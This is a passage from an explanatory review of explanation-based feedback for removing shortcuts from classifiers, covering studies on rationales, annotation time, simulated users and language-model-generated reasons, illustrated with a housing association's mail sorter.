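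Training a model on the reasons it states can change those reasons without changing its behaviour. Hase and Bansal cite four studies that trained models to write explanations with their answers, and none found that the answers improved.

In their experiments on real datasets, Hase and Bansal tested models on examples from the same source as the training data, which may have hidden some benefits. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained a language model to rely on the words that people had marked as reasons, then tested it on text from other sources. The model learned to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows its accuracy with one of their better methods, which penalises the absolute difference between gradient-based word scores and the human marks.

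| Test reviews | Labels only | Labels and marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Short films (same source) | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Products | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Restaurants | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Longer films | 89.8% | 95.5% |

None of the 18 methods tested significantly improved accuracy on the original source, so an ordinary test would have made the marks look useless. Some methods also failed to help on other sources, and one scored only 74.7% on the longer film reviews. The size of the gains is uncertain because the figures are averages of three training runs, and results for the model trained only on labels varied considerably between runs.

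Joshi and colleagues also tested the model on sets of examples in which small edits change the meaning and often the correct answer. The share of reviews it classified correctly in both the original and every edited version rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. For sentence pairs, the same method raised the model's F1 score on a new dataset from 46.2 to 52.4 but did little to help it follow changes in meaning. The share of pairs it got right in every version rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

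### When another shortcut takes over

A correction can also succeed completely for one cue and change nothing. Suppose the tenant's address and signature always appear together and have the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Only their sum affects the output, and the labels might call for

*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 3.

If the clerk's correction forces *w*₁ to zero, training can raise *w*₂ to 3. The sorter then no longer uses the address, but it gives every message from this tenant the same score as before.

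In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures of cars in which a network could use two shortcuts to classify each car as urban or country. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The researchers then balanced the training pictures to stop one or both shortcuts from predicting the type of car. The table shows the accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues, and how many percentage points it changed when cues were misleading.

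| Balanced for | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the training data for background removed the model's weakness to misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the accuracy drop from misleading objects. Balancing for both removed most of the drops but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Only 0.25% of the training pictures had two misleading cues, so there was little balanced data to learn from.

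Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of training pictures, have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test pictures of all kinds lowered a common network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures, to stop networks from relying on texture, increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. However, the test set had only 50 carton pictures, so this is a difference of three pictures.

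A larger drop doesn't always mean the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. Suppose most complaints in the housing association's training data came with a photograph, and the tenant now sends a complaint without one. Its words add 1 to the score, the address adds 2 and the missing photograph subtracts 1.5. The total is 1.5, so the sorter correctly files it as a complaint. Once the address no longer counts, the total falls to −0.5 and the sorter misfiles it. The sorter relies on photographs exactly as much as before, but it has lost the address, a shortcut that happened to favour the correct answer in this case.

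Alavi proves that this happens in a simple model whose shortcuts are independent of one another within each class. The margin by which the model gets an example right is

evidence from the content + shortcuts that agree − shortcuts that mislead.

Removing a shortcut lowers the margin on examples where it pointed to the correct label and raises the margin where it pointed to the wrong one. Accuracy may therefore fall for some groups of examples, but it never falls for the worst group, where every shortcut points to the wrong label. For a stranger's complaint without a photograph, the margin is 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 with both shortcuts in place, −0.5 once the address shortcut is removed, and 1 once both are removed.

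Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Randomising the backgrounds in training reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, which on its own might have led someone to abandon the correction. But accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the watermark was randomised as well.

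### Retraining the last layer instead

Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut without using an explanation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed retraining only the network's last layer on a small balanced dataset, because a network often learns the relevant features well enough even if its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The housing association would need equal numbers of complaints and other messages, both from the tenant and from everyone else.

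In Alavi's tests, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.1% to 92.2% on a standard set of bird photographs, and from 44.8% to 89.9% on portraits where gender was a shortcut for blond hair. Alavi's own method, which used automatically edited pictures, failed on the portraits. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that, on medical data, the retrained models could improve in the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' car pictures, accuracy still dropped by 45.2 points when both cues were misleading, even though the developers had labels for both.

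The main objection is that balanced data may not exist. Developers first have to know what the shortcut is, which may be the very thing they need an explanation to find out. They also need enough examples in which it misleads. In one of Alavi's experiments, the 8,000 training pictures had four shortcuts, each of which was right 95% of the time. The expected number of pictures in which all four misled was

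8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05.

Retraining only the last layer gave 43.6% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on edited pictures. The last layer also can't use features that the rest of the network never learned. When Alavi retrained only the last layer of this network on the edited pictures, accuracy in the worst group was 19.0%. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the same approach reached 95.7% on the birds with watermarks.

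If the housing association has no thank-you notes from the tenant, it can make some by putting the tenant's address on other people's notes. These edited notes are much like Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, so explanation feedback can supply the data that last-layer retraining lacks. But somebody has to check that the edits preserve the label. When Alavi deliberately put the wrong type of bird in 5% of the training pictures with randomised backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

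### Telling a real correction from an apparent one

The most direct test is to swap the addresses in new messages and measure how much the score changes, because counting changed categories can miss a cue when other cues support the same category. Any edit may change the score a little, so the association also needs a baseline. It could compare the change from replacing the tenant's address with a stranger's to the change from replacing one stranger's address with another's. When Alavi used minor changes such as crops as the baseline, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 irrelevant edits. When the baseline was irrelevant edits of the same type as those being tested, it flagged none.

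A sorter that files everything as a complaint would pass this test, so the association must also check that the sorter responds to what a message says. It could change a few words to turn a complaint into a thank-you note, keep the address the same, and count a success only if the sorter files both versions correctly.

Next, it should measure accuracy separately for each combination of cues, such as complaints from strangers without a photograph. An overall average hides errors on rare combinations, and the worst group's accuracy alone doesn't show which shortcut is responsible. Testing on mail from another housing association would show whether the correction still works for different tenants with different habits. None of these test messages should be used to choose the strength of the correction.

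Retraining may change a model even if the feedback is worthless, as Friedrich and colleagues found with arbitrary masks. The association should therefore retrain one copy of the sorter without the clerk's correction and another with a meaningless correction, and repeat each run a few times to see how much the results vary by chance.

Together, these results can also locate the fault. If changing the address still affects the score, training changed the explanation but not the sorter's reliance on the address. If the address no longer matters but the signature matters more than before, the sorter now relies on a different shortcut. If neither matters but the sorter still files the tenant's thank-you notes as complaints, the cause is something the clerk has not yet found.

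## How much effort does explanation feedback take, and can AI supply it?

Studies of explanation feedback often report how much a model improves per corrected example, which can mislead because it leaves out the time people spend giving reasons. Suppose a clerk at the housing association has ten minutes and takes 20 seconds to label a message. The clerk can label 30 messages, or only 15 if marking the words behind each label doubles the time. A label with reasons then has to improve the sorter as much as two plain labels to achieve the same improvement in ten minutes. The clerk could also judge single words without reading any messages, such as whether "leak" suggests a complaint. At 4 seconds each, ten minutes is enough for 150 words.

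These times are invented. Measured times vary a lot between people and tasks.

### Marking the reasons in film reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people classify film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that supported their choice. For each highlighted phrase, a program made a copy of the review without it. Training then pushed the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review *x* and a copy *v*, the classifier's weights *w* should satisfy

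*w* · *x* − *w* · *v* ≥ μ,

where μ is the smallest acceptable difference. In Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, an irrelevant part changes and the answer should stay the same. Here a relevant part disappears and the answer should become less certain.

Two paid students and two of the researchers timed themselves annotating 50 reviews with labels only and 50 with labels and reasons. The table shows their times in seconds per kilobyte of text (roughly 1,000 characters).

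| Person | Label only | Label and reasons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 15 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Student B | 7 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Researcher A | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Researcher B | 25 | 61 | 2.4 |

Giving reasons roughly doubled the time for most annotators, although they marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. Anyone who classifies a review has already found some evidence while reading, so the extra work is mainly marking it.

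With 1,600 training reviews, adding reasons to the labels raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. But if giving reasons doubles the labelling time, 1,600 plain labels take as long as 800 labels with reasons, which gave 89.3%. The advantage then shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.8, or less than two of the 200 test reviews. Student B, who took 4.5 times as long when giving reasons, would probably have done better by only labelling.

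Marking reasons in only half of the reviews was a better use of annotators' time. Training on 800 reviews, 400 of them with reasons, gave 89.2% accuracy. If marking reasons doubles the time a review takes, labeling this set takes as long as labeling 1,200 reviews without reasons, yet accuracy was slightly higher than with 1,600 such reviews. These comparisons are approximate because the reasons used in training came from one researcher who already knew the correct labels.

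### Judging single words

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) found that people took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge whether a word was useful for a topic and 14.3 seconds to label a document. People identified 65% of the 20 words that a program with all the correct labels ranked as most informative, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents. One participant knew little about finance and kept confusing articles on company earnings with articles on acquisitions, but still picked out 14 of the 20 useful words for earnings. Another learned only from the documents that "ct" stood for cents.

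In each training round, the program requested a document's label and showed up to ten words for a person to choose from. It then multiplied the chosen words' counts by ten, which made the classifier rely on them more. The table gives the F1 scores, using word choices taken from the earlier judgements.

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
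| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the same number of labelled documents, adding word judgements improved results on every topic. However, at the measured speeds, labelling seven documents and judging 70 words takes about five minutes, the same as labelling 22 documents. For equal time, labels alone did slightly better on four of the five topics, but adding word judgements did far better on Hurricane Mitch. The hurricane's name nearly defines that topic, and probably few of the 22 documents were about it.

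In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) compared the two kinds of feedback when people spent the same amount of time on each. The program, DUALIST, shows documents on one side of the screen and, on the other, a column for each category listing words that the classifier rates as informative. People can click on these words or type in their own. The classifier is a naive Bayes model that adds 50 imaginary occurrences of each chosen word to its category, much as EluciDebug does when someone drags a bar. It also uses the chosen words to sort unlabelled documents provisionally and learns from the result.

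Five members of Settles's research group each spent six minutes labelling words and documents in each of three collections of university web pages, science newsgroups and film reviews. Clicking on a word took 3.2 seconds on average, typing one in took 5.9, and labelling a document took 10.8. In 13 of the 15 trials, labelling both words and documents worked better than labelling documents alone, and it often reached 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels. In one of the two exceptions, the person supplied only four words. In the other, 71% of the chosen words belonged to one category, which biased the classifier towards it.

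The EluciDebug study seems to contradict this, since half an hour of plain labelling produced its best classifiers. The length of the sessions may explain the difference. DUALIST's users mostly chose words for the first three minutes and then turned to documents, apparently because they had run out of obvious words. Raghavan and colleagues found little benefit from asking about words after the first ten rounds. The clerk might therefore do best by spending a few minutes choosing words and the rest labelling documents.

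### What simulated users leave out

People's time is expensive, so many experiments use simulated users. If researchers have planted a shortcut in images, a program can mark exactly the pixels that contain it. For text, a program with all the correct labels can pick the most informative words. Replaying recorded judgements, as Raghavan and colleagues did, preserves people's mistakes, but it can't show how people would respond to a model that changes as they correct it.

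Simulated users can also make mistakes that people would avoid. In one of Settles's simulations, a program had to supply 100 words even after it ran out of good ones. It gave "south" as a sign of company acquisitions and "proven" as a sign of news about gold, and the extra words made the classifier worse.

More often, simulations are too optimistic. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared real users with simulated ones. On two tasks, only the best participants performed as expected with certain explanations. Time pressure seemed to affect real users more than simulated ones, and some people relied on false rules they had inferred from a few examples. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds that simulations can't show whether real users can turn a robot's request for feedback into useful guidance.

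Adding random errors to simulated feedback only partly solves this. If five clerks judge the same word and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five wrongly believe that messages sent on Mondays are usually complaints, a vote won't correct the error. The arbitrary masks that Friedrich and colleagues tested were closer to the second case, since every mask was wrong, and they ruined one of the methods.

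Missing feedback seems to do less harm. When Zaidan and colleagues randomly deleted some of the highlighted phrases from every review, the results were about the same as when they deleted all the phrases from some reviews. They suspect, though random deletion can't test this, that real "lazy" annotators may even be preferable, because the phrases such annotators notice first are quick to mark and may be the most useful.

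Contradictions are harder to handle. In the same study, the share of one person's phrases that another person had also marked ranged from 40% to 80%. One researcher cited four phrases as evidence for a positive review, although the other had partly marked them as evidence for a negative one. If training used both judgements, the same difference in score would have to be at least μ and at most −μ, which is impossible. The classifier could only compromise or ignore one of them. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes a related theoretical result, in which the guaranteed limit on a learner's mistakes depends on how many times the teacher breaks the rules for giving feedback.

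Some human biases may matter less than researchers feared. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether the quality of people's feedback depends on whether they see a model's mistakes early or late. Across two experiments, 713 participants had six seconds per picture to confirm or move a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a blurred face. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The order had only small and inconsistent effects on the quality of the feedback, which was generally satisfactory. However, the classifier was fictitious, so the experiments don't show how much the participants' remaining errors would have harmed a real one.

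### Can a language model supply the reasons?

Automatically generated reasons for labels predate today's language models. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found them as helpful as human ones for classifying opinions. Language models have extended the idea to many more tasks at very low cost. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that marking errors in 1,000 computer-generated texts costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with a language model. On that task, the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models did worse at marking propaganda techniques, where the best model's agreement score was 0.16, compared with 0.31 for expert annotators.

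A language model can also check reasons instead of writing them. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged whether written reasons had a sound basis. Of the 247 reasons it accepted, a majority of human judges also accepted 238. It rejected 33 that people accepted, so it works better as a strict filter than as a replacement for people. Each judgement cost about $0.017, compared with $0.60 for three people who each spent a minute. At the same hourly wage, ten minutes of the clerk's time would cost as much as nearly 120 of the model's judgements.

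Marking individual words is less reliable. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model found 77% of the important words in film reviews, but 42% of the words it marked were not on the reference list. The researchers kept an example only if the model had predicted its label correctly. This removes obvious failures, but it would keep examples where the model predicted the correct label for the wrong reasons. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl, 2024) found that agreement with people depends heavily on text length and task complexity.

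Whether AI explanations agree with human ones matters less if they improve the corrected model, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added written explanations to the input of four small language models. On a set of 840 sentence pairs, explanations from GPT-4o mini raised average accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, but human explanations raised it by about 10 points more. On 750 health claims, machine-written explanations did better than human ones.

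We can learn little about correcting a model from these gains, because the classifiers also received an explanation with every test example. A mail sorter that worked this way would need somebody to explain each new message before filing it. The comparison may also be unfair to the language models, because Dhaini and colleagues told them not to hint at the answer, while people had written their explanations to justify it.

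Reasons can also go into a prompt. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), human-written reasons raised one model's F1 score by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. Machine-written reasons helped more consistently, perhaps because their fixed structure suits a language model better. These results come from a single classification task.

Some systems automate the whole correction. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes one that alters a feature of a picture and uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to determine whether the change is relevant to the task. The altered picture keeps its original label if the change is irrelevant, and the vision-language model assigns a new label if it is relevant. The system then trains the classifier on these pictures. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025)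 reports that removing shortcuts found automatically, such as a fork beside an apple pie, worked at least as well as removing those found by people.

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model it corrects. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined language models that replace people in tests of how informative explanations are. The replacement must predict another model's answers, half of which are wrong. Always giving the correct answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% requires predicting at least 40% of the mistakes. The paper found that replacements can score highly without seeing the explanations or the other model's answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is informative, and two models that make the same mistakes may also accept the same bad reasons.

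### Taste and values

A language model could probably have made the clerk's objection to the tenant's address, because that took only general knowledge. But a person would have had to supply the fact that the tenant's caseworker wants every message from that address flagged, or that a viewer watched three cartoons with a nephew.

*TellOnce* (2026) measured how well a simulated user could reproduce the corrections five AI researchers had given coding agents. In the 357 cases where a researcher had made a correction, the simulated feedback captured the preference behind it only about two thirds of the time, even though many preferences in programming are conventional.

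Tests of AI feedback can hide this problem because they often compare the AI with a human majority. In Movva and colleagues' study, an estimated 18% of people preferred paragraphs to lists. An AI that always answered for the majority would agree with the other 82% and be wrong about this group every time. Collecting more of its feedback would only reinforce the majority's preference in the model. The problem is greater for questions of value. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.84 between two people who checked which words made a film review positive or negative, and lower agreement on hate speech, where people focus on different aspects of the context.

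Developers can save some effort by letting an AI propose reasons for people to confirm or change. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people took about 50% longer to label the emotions in texts from scratch than to correct a model's labels. They also agreed slightly more with each other and the model when they saw its labels first, which may be a sign of anchoring. Researchers can detect anchoring with sports emails by comparing people's answers with the correct ones. They have no correct answers to check against for a viewer's taste in films, so they might not be able to tell whether a suggestion matched the viewer's opinion or changed it.
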